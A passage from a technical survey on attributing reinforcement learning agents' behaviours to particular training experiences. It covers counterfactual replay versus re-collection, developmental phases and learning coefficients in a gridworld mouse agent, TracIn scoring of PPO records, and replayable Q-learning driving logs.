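The correction shrinks quickly as learning slows down. For a two-armed bandit whose arms pay either 0 or 1, Rege proves that the gap between the two influences is at most proportional to the square of the learning rate, as long as the policy stays away from certainty. If p always lies between some number k and 1 − k, and no learning rate exceeds k/(1 − k), then with a constant learning rate α and n rounds still to come the gap is at most

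M · n² · α² / (16k³)

where M is the most that the behavior of interest can change per unit change in p.

The learning rate of 0.5 in the worked example is too large for this theorem. At 0.1, which is small enough, suppressing the first update lowers the final probability by 0.0469 under replay and 0.0494 under re-collection, a gap of 0.0025. Halving the learning rate to 0.05 cuts the gap to about a quarter of that, 0.0006. The effect only halves, so replay accounts for 97.5% of it, up from 95%.

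This is reassuring for short stretches of training but less so for long ones, because the bound also grows with the square of the number of rounds left. Developers who halve the learning rate often train for longer to compensate, and if they double the number of rounds, the bound does not shrink. The true gap may be far below the bound, but the theorem does not generally justify ignoring the second way in which events act. Researchers have begun to build estimators of both parts for larger agents, and *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls it an open question when the effect on later data dominates.

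### A reward that seems to work against itself

With large learning steps, the two counterfactuals can disagree about whether a reward made an action more or less likely. Rege proves this with another two-round bandit. The agent starts with a probability of 1/4 for arm 1, pulls it and receives a reward of 1. The first update, with a learning rate of (ln 3)/4 (about 0.275), raises the probability to exactly 1/2. Arm 1 always gives a reward, arm 0 almost always does, and the second learning rate is greater than 1. The first reward then has a negative influence on the final probability of arm 1 under average replay and a positive one under re-collection.

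Rege leaves the last two quantities open, so suppose that the second learning rate is 1.5 and that arm 0 gives a reward 95% of the time. If arm 1 is rewarded in round 2, an agent that learned from the first reward goes from a 1/2 probability of choosing arm 1 to 0.953. An agent that never learned from the first reward starts the round at 1/4 and ends at 0.993, so it becomes more committed to arm 1. This odd result occurs because the update is divided by the probability of the pull, which gives the agent that starts at 1/4 twice the push.

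Averaged over all possible second rounds, suppressing the first update raises the final probability by 0.012 under replay but lowers it by 0.223 under re-collection. The drop occurs because the altered agent pulls arm 1 in only a quarter of second rounds, compared with half for the original, and with steps this large the final policy depends almost entirely on which arm is rewarded in round 2.

In the body of the paper, Rege gives a different explanation for why the signs can differ. The learner pulls the worse arm, receives nothing, and so moves towards the better arm. Replay supposedly leaves out this correction. That seems to conflict with the paper's own update rule, under which a reward of zero causes no update, so suppressing such an event would change nothing under either counterfactual. The explanation would need a different kind of rule, such as one based on the advantage, in which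 a lower-than-expected reward makes the action less likely. The proof does not depend on this explanation, and it starts from a rewarded pull.

It is unclear how often something like this happens in real training. The construction relies on steps so large that the policy overshoots, and PPO, the algorithm that trained the maze agent, discourages large policy changes in a single update. Still, the theorem shows that an effect measured by replay can have the opposite sign from the same effect measured by re-collection, so we can't assume that replay at worst understates the effect.

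### What a tracing claim has to state

Rege sorts earlier work on data attribution by three choices: which unit's influence is studied, which future follows once that unit changes, and which behavior is the target. Two studies can disagree about where a behavior came from just because they made different choices.

Rege's unit is a single event at a particular moment in training. The same pull with the same reward can have a different effect in round 2 than in round 1, because it updates a different policy. Shard theory is about sets of similar events, and the effect of a set is not the sum of the effects of its single events. In the worked example, suppose the agent pulls arm 1 in both rounds and ends at 0.843. Suppressing either update alone, with the data held fixed, leaves it at 0.731, a loss of 0.112. Suppressing both leaves it at 0.5, a loss of 0.343, which is about 1.5 times the sum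 of the two single losses. The hundred juice events pose the same problem on a larger scale. A test of the historical criterion should therefore suppress the whole set at once, much as Nautiyal (2026) does in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* with a set of rewarded rollouts from a language model.

Suppressing an update can mean setting its weight to zero, which leaves the experience in place, or deleting the episode or changing its reward, which alters what happened. In a bandit, deleting the first round has the same effect as ignoring it, because only the policy carries over. The effects would differ in an environment where the agent uses something up or moves somewhere new.

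Authors most easily leave the choice of future unstated. A researcher who reruns a learner on stored batches has chosen replay, and one who restarts training in the environment has chosen re-collection, even if they don't say so. Some methods do not clearly answer either question. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their scores for recent experiences lack a clear counterfactual interpretation, mainly because it is hard to trace causes when an agent and its data keep affecting each other.

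Reward is the usual target measure in reinforcement learning, but it can hide the effects that matter in a study of shards. In the second bandit, the arms give almost equal rewards. Suppressing the first update under re-collection lowers the final probability of arm 1 by 0.223 but lowers the expected reward per pull by only about 0.011. An event can therefore create a strong preference while barely changing the agent's score. For a shard, the target would have to be narrower still, measuring the strength of one influence in the contexts where it is active, at a stated point in training.

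For the maze agent, a claim with all three parts might be that if we suppressed every update from the 3×3 mazes and let the altered mouse gather its own later episodes, the fully trained mouse would choose the cheese at fewer forks.

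## A gridworld agent followed from checkpoint to checkpoint

A claim like the one about the maze agent is easier to test if the researcher knows when the mouse began to prefer the cheese. She can estimate this roughly from checkpoints, then concentrate on the episodes around that time.

Developmental interpretability studies how a network's structure forms during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, divides the field into two strands. One follows features and mechanisms through a series of checkpoints. The other uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same behavior, to look for stages in training. *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, an early statement of the agenda, asked whether enough of a network's structure forms in sudden transitions for this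 approach to be useful. *Announcing Timaeus*, which introduced a research organization devoted to the agenda, said the strongest criticism its founders knew was that nobody could yet say how common such transitions were.

In 2022 McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in successive checkpoints of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The gridworld agent below is far simpler, so we can check almost everything about its behavior.

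### The grid and the training runs

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a small agent similar to the 2023 maze agent, but to test a theory about learning in stages rather than shard theory. Their grid is 13 by 13 with a wall around the edge and no maze inside, which leaves 11 by 11 open squares. The mouse and the cheese start on different squares, so there are 14,520 possible starts. Reaching the cheese on step T earns γ^(T−1), where γ is the discount rate. With γ at 0.98, reaching it on the tenth step earns 0.83. The mouse gets nothing if time runs out first.

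The mixing parameter α is the probability that the cheese is placed on a random square rather than in the top-left corner. Most of the results use α = 0.6, which puts the cheese in the corner in 40% of episodes.

The agents learned by REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that uses the update given at the start but replaces the advantage with the discounted future reward. Reward here is never negative, so an episode can only push the policy towards the actions taken, and an episode without cheese contributes nothing. Every reinforcement event is therefore an episode in which the mouse got the cheese. Each update pools 9,600 episodes, and a run of 8,138 updates, or about 78 million episodes, takes roughly three hours on one consumer graphics card.

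### The phases

The policy stays almost the same for long stretches, which Elliott and colleagues call phases, and then changes quickly. They assign a checkpoint to a phase if its action probabilities, over all 14,520 states, are close enough to those of an ideal version of that phase.

In phase 1, the mouse moves up or left with equal probability, regardless of where it or the cheese is. The mouse eventually reaches the corner this way, but wastes moves bumping into walls.

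In phase 2 the mouse takes a shortest path to the corner. In phase 2a it ignores the cheese, while in phase 2b it chooses a shortest path that passes through the cheese whenever there is one. In phase 3 the mouse goes straight to the cheese, wherever it is. The long plateaus are in phases 1 and 2b.

With α at 0, the mouse never has a reason to leave the corner policy, and it goes to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. With α at 1, it skips the corner phases. To see what happens in between, Elliott and colleagues trained agents at twelve combinations of α and γ, with 14 or 15 runs of each. Every agent jumped from phase 1 to phase 3 at α = 0.6 or 0.7 and γ = 0.99, but only some did at α = 0.7 and γ = 0.98.

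A higher discount rate keeps the mouse in phase 1 for longer, presumably because wasted moves cost it less. A simple formula predicts the number of updates needed to get from phase 1 to phase 2b, with an error of at most about 9%:

updates ≈ −180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

At α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 this gives about 990 updates. Raising α from 0.4 to 0.6 adds about 140 updates, so the mouse takes longer to learn the direct route to the corner when there are fewer corner episodes. We would expect this if those episodes teach it the route, but it is harder to reconcile with the paper's remark that a higher α gives the mouse more incentive to leave phase 1.

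### Regret, complexity and a switch between solutions

Regret is the gap between the best possible average return and the return the policy actually gets:

G(w) = R_max − R(w)

where w is the network's parameters. Because the grid is so small, the exact regret of every checkpoint can be calculated.

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures the complexity of a solution by how precisely its parameters have to be set. The nearby parameter settings whose regret is within a small amount ε of the solution's own fill a volume that shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε gets smaller. With a single parameter, λ is 1/2 if regret grows with the square of the distance from the best value, and 1/4 if it grows with the fourth power, because regret is then flatter near the best value. A parameter that doesn't affect regret adds nothing to λ. A low LLC therefore means that many nearby settings do about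 equally well.

Elliott and colleagues prove a result about an idealized learner, which spreads its belief over all parameter settings and shifts it towards those with low regret as episodes accumulate. After n episodes, this learner favors whichever region U of parameter space has the lowest free energy:

F_n(U) = n · G_n(w₀) + λ(U) · log n + smaller terms

Here w₀ is the best setting in the region and G_n is the regret estimated from the n episodes. The regret term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only with its logarithm. A simple solution with high regret can win at first, but a complex one with lower regret wins eventually. If the complex solution has an LLC higher by Δλ and a regret lower by ΔG, the switch comes at the n* that satisfies

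n* / log n* = Δλ / ΔG

This example is not from the paper, but it uses the paper's LLC estimates. At α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the best possible return on this grid is 0.864. The phase 2b policy gets a return of 0.490, because the mouse reaches the cheese only when it starts neither above the cheese nor to its left. The policy's regret is 0.373. The average LLC was 126 in phase 2 and 329 in phase 3, so Δλ/ΔG is about 542 and n* is about 4,570.

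| Episodes | Free energy, corner policy | Free energy, cheese policy | Favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,245 | 2,271 | corner |
| 4,570 | 2,770 | 2,770 | neither |
| 10,000 | 4,897 | 3,027 | cheese |

The real agents took much longer to switch. A single update uses 9,600 episodes, so by this calculation the switch should come during the first update. In the run that Elliott and colleagues illustrate, the mouse was still going to the corner after 2,000 updates, or about 19 million episodes. They claim only that the theory predicts the order of the phases and a rise in the LLC at each transition, and they leave open how the idealized learner relates to gradient descent. The theorem also needs an extra technical condition for solutions that are not optimal, such as the corner policy, and this condition would have to be checked case by case.

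A more ordinary explanation for the long wait is that a mouse that almost never moves down or right is almost never rewarded for doing so. REINFORCE learns only from episodes that end in cheese, so its updates would shift the mouse very little towards the better policy. This explanation does not involve complexity, and a later experiment with the same kind of agent fits it rather well.

### What happened to the LLC

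To estimate the LLC at a checkpoint, Elliott and colleagues took thousands of small, noisy training steps from it, with a pull back towards the starting parameters. The estimate is the average rise in regret over these steps, multiplied by 1,000. Each checkpoint's estimate took about five hours of computing, longer than training the agent.

They did this for 25 agents that differed only in their random seeds. The LLC averaged 28.4 in phase 1, with a standard deviation of 5.7 between estimates. It rose sharply at each transition as the regret fell, averaging 126 (± 47) in phase 2 and 329 (± 85) in phase 3. The size of the network's weights rose steadily, so growing weights alone do not explain the sharp increases in the LLC. The LLC is also not just regret on another scale, since the averages for the three phases do not lie on a straight line when plotted against regret.

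The absolute values are less reliable than their order. An estimate of 329 means that the noise raised regret by 0.33 on average, which is a lot when the best possible return is 0.864. The noisy copies behaved very differently from the checkpoint, whereas the LLC by definition describes the checkpoint's immediate surroundings.

In every run, the LLC then fell gradually during phase 3, although the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues take this to mean that training kept simplifying how the network implemented a fixed policy. Redman (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*, found something similar with quite different measures, which treat an agent as a control system. In some tasks, those measures kept changing while the agent's reward stayed flat, and the reward later improved. The mouse's policy, by contrast, was already close to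 optimal when the LLC fell.

The LLC can also be measured using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. The policies of phases 2 and 3 are both perfect in these episodes, so behavior in them cannot reveal the transition. The LLC often still spiked or changed slope at the transition, though these estimates were much noisier. Learning to find cheese elsewhere seems to have also changed how the network handled the corner episodes it had already mastered.

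### Which episodes taught the mouse to go to the corner

The checkpoints show when the corner-seeking tendency appears, and the comparisons across α show broadly what causes it. Agents trained without the extra corner episodes learn to seek cheese without going through a corner-seeking phase, while agents trained only on corner episodes learn to seek the corner and ignore cheese elsewhere. The causal reading of the historical criterion requires this kind of selectivity. It is a clear advance on the 2023 maze agent, which was only ever rewarded for cheese and corner together.

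The corner episodes may not have formed the tendency alone. When the cheese is on a random square, the mouse can reach it using only up and left moves in about 29% of episodes. At α = 0.6, these make up 17.5% of all episodes, while episodes with the cheese in the corner make up 40%. Once the mouse follows the phase 2b policy, roughly three in ten of its rewards therefore come from episodes with randomly placed cheese, and these rewards also reinforce going up and left.

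These episodes count as "similar" to the corner episodes if the similarity rule concerns the moves the mouse made, but not if it concerns where the cheese was. Changing α cannot separate the two groups, because it changes how common both are.

A researcher could test this directly by going back to a checkpoint shortly before phase 2 and continuing training in two sets of runs. The first set would give zero weight to some of the corner episodes, and the second would give zero weight to an equal number of the random episodes that up and left moves solve. If the corner policy appeared later in the first set, the corner episodes would have contributed more per episode. At three hours or less per run, thirty runs would take under four days on one card. Neither this experiment nor anything else in the paper measures the effect of a single episode, which would surely be too small to detect among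 78 million.

### Leaving out 22 starting positions

In a follow-up, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, the same team (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) came closer to identifying particular episodes by asking how each part of the network would respond if one starting position became slightly more common. A susceptibility is the rate at which that part's complexity, measured by an LLC restricted to its parameters, would change. The term comes from physics, and *Patterning* (2026), which applies the idea to language models, compares it to the way a material's magnetization changes in an external magnetic field.

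To estimate a susceptibility, Elliott and colleagues again make noisy copies of a checkpoint, this time disturbing only one part of the network. They then check whether the copies with the highest overall regret also do especially badly from the chosen start. The susceptibility describes how an idealized learner at that checkpoint would respond to a hypothetical change in the mix of starts. It does not measure the effect of any past episode. Influence functions, a standard tool of data attribution, have a related weakness, since they ignore the order of training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) argues that ignoring order fails for deep networks, because an example that helps a model learn "dog" early on may later make it worse at telling poodles from terriers. The records that matter most to a reinforcement learner can also change over training.

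Researchers can still use susceptibilities to decide what to investigate. In phase 1, most starts from which up and left moves fail had susceptibilities near zero, but two small groups did not. In one, the mouse starts in the top row and the cheese is just below the corner. In the other, the mouse starts in the left column and the cheese is just to the right of the corner. Elliott and colleagues suspected that these starts helped the mouse reach phase 3 later, so they trained 100 agents without those starts.

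Only 67.0% of these agents reached phase 3 by the end of training, compared with 91.4% of 105 ordinary agents. In a control group of 100 agents trained without the mirror-image starts near the opposite corner, 89.0% reached it. The ban also slowed the agents. After 5,000 updates, 18% of them had reached phase 3, compared with 35% of the ordinary agents.

The two groups contain at most 22 of the 14,520 possible starts and account for fewer than one in a thousand training episodes at α = 0.6. Their large effect makes sense if the mouse's main problem was a lack of exploration. From these starts, a mouse that goes up and left gets stuck in the corner next to the cheese. One stray step down or right then earns the reward, and the mouse has many chances to take it before time runs out. This explanation is an inference from the layout of the grid.

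This experiment comes closer than any other on these agents to testing the historical criterion. Elliott and colleagues chose a set of similar starts in advance, removed it, let the altered agents gather their own data, and compared them with agents that had lost an equally large set. However, they measured whether the whole policy changed, not the strength of an influence inside the network. Two thirds of the agents still reached phase 3 without these starts, so the starts make the change more likely but are not necessary for it.

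### Whether the old tendency survives

A mouse in phase 3 no longer goes to the corner unless the cheese is there. The corner-seeking computations might still be in the network, active when the cheese is up and to the left, with newer computations handling the other cases. Or the network may have replaced them with something that works the same way in every direction. Elliott and colleagues draw a similar contrast between the usual view of training, in which later policies refine and add to earlier ones, and their own, in which a transition can change the underlying algorithm. Shard theory could accommodate either possibility, but the finished mouse would still contain a corner-seeking influence with a traceable history only if the original computations remained.

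Early in phase 3, the susceptibilities fell into two clusters, one for the starts that the corner policy had already solved and one for the rest. This looks like an old, simple routine alongside a new, more complex one, and the follow-up was designed to test that idea. At α = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, some agents go through phase 2 and others skip it, yet all end up with nearly the same policy. If a routine left over from phase 2 causes the clusters, the clusters should differ less in agents that skipped phase 2.

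The result at the end of training seemed to support this. The 79 agents that had visited phase 2 treated the two kinds of start more differently than the 25 that had skipped it. But they had also reached phase 3 later, so their clusters had less time to fade. When Elliott and colleagues compared all the agents 6,000 updates after they had entered phase 3, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant, though a weak correlation with the time spent in phase 2 remained.

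A second test gave the opposite of the expected result. The team pushed the network's internal activity towards what it would have been with the cheese on the other side of the mouse, and measured how hard they had to push before the mouse stopped favoring the correct move. Agents were harder to mislead when the correct move was up or left than when it was down or right. A leftover corner routine should make this gap larger in agents that had been through phase 2, but it was larger in those that had skipped it (0.30 against 0.18 at the end of training, in units of the push). All these agents had trained with the cheese in the corner at least half the time, so the gap could have come directly from those episodes, without an earlier corner-seeking policy. The historical criterion concerns reinforcement events, which can affect an agent without first producing an observable habit.

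Marks of this kind can also have nothing to do with reward. In 101 agents trained with the cheese always on a random square, training favored no direction. About 79% of them still treated one or two directions differently from the rest early on, and which directions depended mostly on the network's random starting parameters. Training could also produce this pattern. When 30% of episodes had the mouse directly to the right of the cheese, that direction became the only one treated differently in 77 of 100 agents, compared with around 15% normally. Someone who found such an asymmetry could not tell from a single network whether training or chance had produced it.

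By the end of training, the special directions had almost vanished from the susceptibilities. The test that had found them in 80 of 101 agents early in phase 3 found them in only 2 of 97. But the directions identified early were still harder to mislead at the end, and the early checkpoint predicted this better than the final one did. This may be the best argument for keeping checkpoints when tracing influences, because a researcher with only the finished network would have missed a lasting property of the agent.

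Elliott and colleagues cannot say whether training quickly erased a real leftover routine or the clusters were only a passing effect of a recent transition.

### Checkpoints of larger agents

On a grid, a researcher can list every state and describe the whole policy. With larger agents, she must choose something inside the network to follow. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracked which parts of the screen influenced agents learning Atari games. In Breakout, where a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, agents trained by different algorithms began alike, relying less on the bricks and score and more on the ball and paddle. Later they diverged, even at equal levels of skill. Agents trained by two of the algorithms relied heavily on the bricks and did far worse when the bricks changed color. The learning algorithm therefore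 affects what an agent learns from its rewards.

In language models, recognizing the same feature in two checkpoints is a problem. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into a large set of parts, only a few of them active at once. Separately trained autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so feature 50 at one checkpoint is unrelated to feature 50 at the next. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) matches features between neighboring checkpoints by how similarly they respond to the same text, but it does so in ordinary pretraining, before any reward. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead trained one autoencoder on activity pooled from all the checkpoints, so that each number referred to the same feature throughout.

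Du and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints as it learned from reward to solve mathematics problems. Only about ten features changed much. Those that grew stronger mostly related to layout and notation, such as the start of a new step or the edges of a formula, and about 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps. When the researchers strengthened these features in the original model, its score under strict formatting rules rose from 5% to 19%, about the same as the 17.5% of the model trained by reward.

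Reward seems to have mostly strengthened influences that were already there. After training, a related model solved 29 problems it had previously gotten wrong, but the untrained version could solve all of them within 64 attempts. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared models before and after training and found that reinforcement learning mainly changed the strength of existing features, whereas training on worked examples added many new ones. Longer training may do more, since another 2,000 steps raised the share of correct answers in Du and colleagues' model from 30% to 41%, ignoring formatting. They did not try to trace which rollouts had strengthened which features.

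## Scoring single experiences in driving, landing and walking tasks

Elliott and colleagues could test 22 starting positions because they already suspected that those positions mattered. A researcher who didn't know which experiences to suspect would have to retrain the agent once for each experience, which is far too slow. Gradient-based attribution avoids retraining by using the original training run to estimate how much each experience strengthened or weakened a chosen behavior.

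### Comparing two directions

When an agent learns from an experience, the update moves its parameters a short way in some direction. A behavior also has a direction, the one in which moving the parameters would strengthen it fastest. The experience strengthened the behavior if the two directions roughly agree, weakened it if they are opposed, and did neither if they are at right angles.

Let f(θ) measure the behavior, for instance as the log probability of braking in a certain situation. Suppose that at step j an experience z moves the parameters by η_j u_j(z), where η_j is the learning rate and u_j(z) is the push from that experience. For a small move, the slope of f gives the approximate change:

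f(θ_j + η_j u_j(z)) − f(θ_j) ≈ η_j ∇f(θ_j) · u_j(z)

The dot is an inner product: multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. The error in this first-order approximation shrinks with the square of the step. Adding up the changes over every step that used the experience gives its TracIn score:

TracIn(z) = Σ_j η_j ∇f(θ_j) · u_j(z)

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the score for supervised learning, with the model's error on one test example as the target. When an update pools several examples, there is no obvious way to divide the exact change in this error among them, but the approximation is easy to divide because it is a sum with one term for each example. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the approximate and actual changes at each step had a correlation of 0.978.

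In a made-up example, a driver can only slow down or speed up, and has two adjustable numbers. Raising the first makes slowing more likely everywhere, and raising the second does so only when there is a car close ahead. Both start at zero, so the driver slows half the time. The target is slowing behind a car, and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Experience | Advantage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Slowed behind a car | +1 | 0.050 |
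| Sped up behind a car | −1 | 0.050 |
| Slowed on an open road | +1 | 0.025 |
| Slowed on an open road | −1 | −0.025 |

Learning from the first experience alone would raise the log probability of slowing behind a car by 0.049, so the approximation is close. Slowing on an open road gets half the score because it changes only the number that both situations share. If the driver had no separate number for cars ahead, slowing would score the same in both places. The score therefore depends on which situations the policy treats alike at the time, and that changes during training. Similarly, when Garima and colleagues used the scores to find mislabeled images, they found more deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more trucks with a later one.

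In an idealized version of TracIn that trains on one example at a time and uses exact changes, the scores of all the examples add up to the total change in the target over training. If a baby has a hundred juice events, each gets a share of the credit, even though removing any one would change little. Garima and colleagues count this sharing of credit as an advantage over methods that estimate the effect of removal. It both helps and complicates the causal reading of the historical criterion, because a TracIn score does not estimate what would have happened without the experience. An experience can score highly even if others would have made up for its absence.

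### PPO, one round at a time

The driving agent described below learned by PPO, as the 2023 maze agent did. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO to learn more from each batch of records by making several passes over it, while older methods typically made only one. A round consists of collecting a batch and training on it. Each record holds the situation, the action, the reward, the probability the policy assigned to the action, and an estimate of the advantage. The estimate relies on a critic, which predicts future reward and is either a separate network or part of the policy network. The advantage is positive if things turn out better than the critic predicted.

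Several passes over the same batch can push the policy too far. PPO therefore compares the action's probability now with its probability when the policy took it:

ratio = π_θ(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

For each record, the algorithm tries to increase

min(ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where A is the advantage and "clip" keeps the ratio between the two limits. Say ε is 0.2 and the action's probability starts at 0.5. With a positive advantage, the record stops pushing once the probability reaches 0.6. With a negative advantage, it stops at 0.4. Schulman and colleagues tried this on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it.

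The limit also affects attribution, because a record that has reached it has a gradient of zero, so that step adds nothing to its score. The same record can matter in the first pass over a batch but not in the last.

Within a round, the batch stays fixed, so TracIn can be applied much as in supervised learning. The updated policy then collects a new batch for the next round. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu and colleagues therefore scored each record only for its effect within its own round. In their control, navigation and driving tasks, each round made ten passes over 2,048 records, so each score is the sum of ten small effects.

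They used two targets. The action target is log π_θ(a | s), the log probability of one chosen action in one chosen situation. The return target stands in for how well the agent does overall:

f_return(θ) = average of A(s, a) · log π_θ(a | s) over the round's batch

This target rises when the policy makes better-than-average actions more likely. The actual return would be a noisier target, and it has no fixed test set because the situations an agent meets depend on its policy.

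The records with the worst scores on the return target tended to have inaccurate advantages. In FrozenLake, a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes, the most harmful records included moves away from the goal with positive estimated advantages and moves towards it with negative ones. When Hu and colleagues re-estimated the advantages by averaging over many visits, they found that those in the harmful records often had the wrong sign. A log of rewards is therefore not enough for tracing, because an error in the critic's estimate can strengthen an action that didn't help the agent. Udell expected crude credit assignment to strengthen twitches in a similar way.

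### How a driving agent learned to slow down

The case closest to shard theory is an agent that drives on a simulated highway. It observes the position and speed of its own car and a few others, and can change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing. It gains reward for speed and loses it for collisions. Hu and colleagues chose a situation where the agent was close behind another car, with "slower" as the target action. They then looked at which records most strengthened that action in each of 100 rounds.

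At first, the agent in the top records had either slowed down with a positive advantage or done something else with a negative one. The records had little else in common, and the situation hardly affected their ranking.

Later, the top records still had this pattern, but they also came from similar situations, in which the agent was following another car. Hu and colleagues call this semantic clustering and take it as a sign that the agent had learned to generalize across such situations.

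Towards the end, most scores were close to zero and were largely noise. The top records no longer came from recognizable situations, though the link between action and advantage remained. Hu and colleagues found the same three phases in Acrobot, where an agent swings a two-part arm up to a certain height.

To measure the clustering, they treated records as points in a network, joined by stronger links if the situations were more alike. The roughness of the scores is

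roughness = Σ w_ij (I_i − I_j)² / Σ w_ij

where I_i is the score of record i divided by the largest score in the round, and w_ij is the strength of the link between records i and j. Roughness is low if records from similar situations have similar scores.

Suppose two records come from driving behind a car and two from driving on an open road. The links within each pair have strength 1, and the four links between the pairs have strength 0.1. If both records from behind a car score 1 and both from the open road score 0.1, the roughness is 0.135. If instead each pair has one score of 1 and one of 0.1, the roughness is 0.74. For the driving agent, roughness started high, fell sharply as the clustering appeared, and then stayed low with small fluctuations.

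Roughness therefore supports the change from the first phase to the second, but it does not distinguish the second from the third. It includes only records with positive scores. The strength of a link depends on how similar the two situations are in the fully trained network's representations. The network may have grouped situations differently in the early rounds, so a measure based on its representations at the time could have looked smoother.

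Some of the pattern follows from how the score works. For the weights in the last layer of a policy network, the score is roughly a product of the advantage, a comparison of the two actions, and a comparison of the network's internal activity in the two situations. If a network early in training responds to every situation in much the same way, the last factor hardly varies, and the ranking depends mostly on the advantage and the actions. This would explain the first phase, though it is an inference from the formula. The formula alone does not determine which situations the network will later treat as alike, so that part of the pattern is an empirical finding.

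The second phase is the closest published match we found to Pope and Turner's "similar historical reinforcement events". The events that most strengthened slowing behind a car were ones in which the agent was behind a car, and Hu and colleagues found this without grouping the events in advance. They were not testing shard theory, and the result fits it only partly. The agent was already becoming more likely to slow down in the first phase, when the events responsible for the change came from many different situations. The definition excludes these early events if "similar" refers to the situation, but if it refers to the action and the sign of the advantage, they count and the later clustering by situation has no special importance.

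Many other theories would also predict the clustering, along with most other matches between context and history. Hu and colleagues measured only the probability of an action, not an influence inside the network. They did not test whether the agent would still slow down after the clustered records were removed, since their removal experiments used the return target.

### A driving log that can be replayed exactly

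Removing experiences is easy for a simpler kind of driving agent. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) trained one in a simulator by Q-learning, which keeps a table of the future reward expected from each action in each situation, and saved every update. Replaying this log without chosen experiences would show exactly what the agent would have learned without them, at least if its later data stay the same.

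One experiment examined experiences that involved a hazard, such as leaving the road or coming too close to a pedestrian. On the full route, the trained agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting points. Replaying the last 1,200 episodes without the hazardous experiences produced an agent that never reached the goal. Keeping the experiences but removing the penalties had the same result.

They then took 47 decisions from shortly before these altered agents failed, at points where the original agent would have acted differently. For each decision, they searched for the smallest group of hazardous experiences whose removal, or loss of penalty, would change the original agent's choice. In 46 cases, changing a group in this way made the original agent choose the failing agent's action, and the median group had one experience. In 29 of those 46, the group consisted of earlier attempts at the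 same action in the same situation. In most of the others, it came from the situation that the action led to.

In one of these cases, the agent chose to brake and steer left instead of driving straight on. Irfan and colleagues traced this to episode 435, when driving straight on from the same situation had taken it off the road. The agent's expected reward for braking was 6.14 points higher than for driving straight on. Removing that one experience would have made it 1.49 points lower, whereas removing only the penalty would have left it 0.48 points higher, partly because the episode had ended there and no more reward could follow.

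This is more direct evidence than a gradient score, but the problem of similarity hardly arises in this agent. Each entry in the table has its own value, so an experience mainly affects the situation where it happened and the ones leading up to it. Removing the same number of hazardous experiences elsewhere never changed a decision, as Irfan and colleagues expected for a table. Many of the agent's choices were also near ties, so one experience could change them more easily. A result this clean is unlikely in a neural network, where situations share parameters.

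### Removing harmful records

Hu and colleagues tested whether their scores could predict how removing records would affect the agent's overall performance. For each round separately, they dropped every record with a negative score on the return target, went back to the policy at the start of the round, and retrained it on the rest. The new policy usually earned a higher return than the original, while dropping a similar number of records at random usually made it worse.

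The test sometimes failed. In the ninth round of the highway task, ordinary training had made the agent worse, and removing the supposedly harmful records did not help. The return target relies on the same estimated advantages as the training, so it is least reliable when those estimates are misleading.

Hu and colleagues then filtered the records in every round and let the improved policy collect the next batch. Across six tasks, training with filtering needed 20 to 67% fewer rounds to match the best result of ordinary training. Random filtering did worse than no filtering. The gains look a little larger than a new user could expect, because they tried several filtering rates and reported the best one for each task. The best rate was half of the negative records in the simpler tasks but only a sixteenth in BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground. Dropping all the negative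 records usually worked less well than dropping some of them, probably because the effects of single records do not add up.

Filtering works if the scores are right on average about which records help the agent earn reward. Tracing a decision influence requires scores that are right about which records formed one particular tendency, and those may be different records. For example, a record that taught the agent a bad habit might lower its return and still be the most important record in forming that habit.

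### Following a record into later rounds

A score for one round misses a record's later effects. Liu and colleagues studied these effects in LunarLander, a task in which the agent fires small engines to land a spacecraft on a pad, by removing single records and measuring the effect after different numbers of rounds. Two records that helped to steady the lander looked harmful at first but proved helpful in the long run, and other records did the reverse. One-round scores also tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

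Their method, RL-IF, estimates how the final policy would differ if one use of a record in training had not happened. It follows the resulting shift in the parameters, Δ, through every later update. If the learning rate is η, a batch has b records and the record's training loss is ℓ, the shift begins as

Δ = (η/b) ∇ℓ(θ, z)

For the rest of that round, only the matrix A below acts on the shift, since the data are already collected. In each later round t, update number j changes it according to

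Δ_t,j = A_t,j · Δ_t,j−1 + B_t,j · Δ_t,0

where Δ_t,0 is the shift at the start of the round. The two matrices are

A = I − (η/b) H

B = −(η/b) Σ ∇ℓ(x) ∇log P(x)ᵀ

H is the sum of the loss curvature over the batch, and P(x) is the probability that the policy collects record x. The inner product of the final shift with ∇f estimates the effect of the removal on the target.

The A term covers what Liu and colleagues call the optimization effect, in which a different starting point changes how the network learns from the same later data. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an average curvature of 2, each update multiplies a shift in a single parameter by 0.8, so about a tenth of the shift remains after ten updates. With a curvature of −2, the shift would grow about sixfold.

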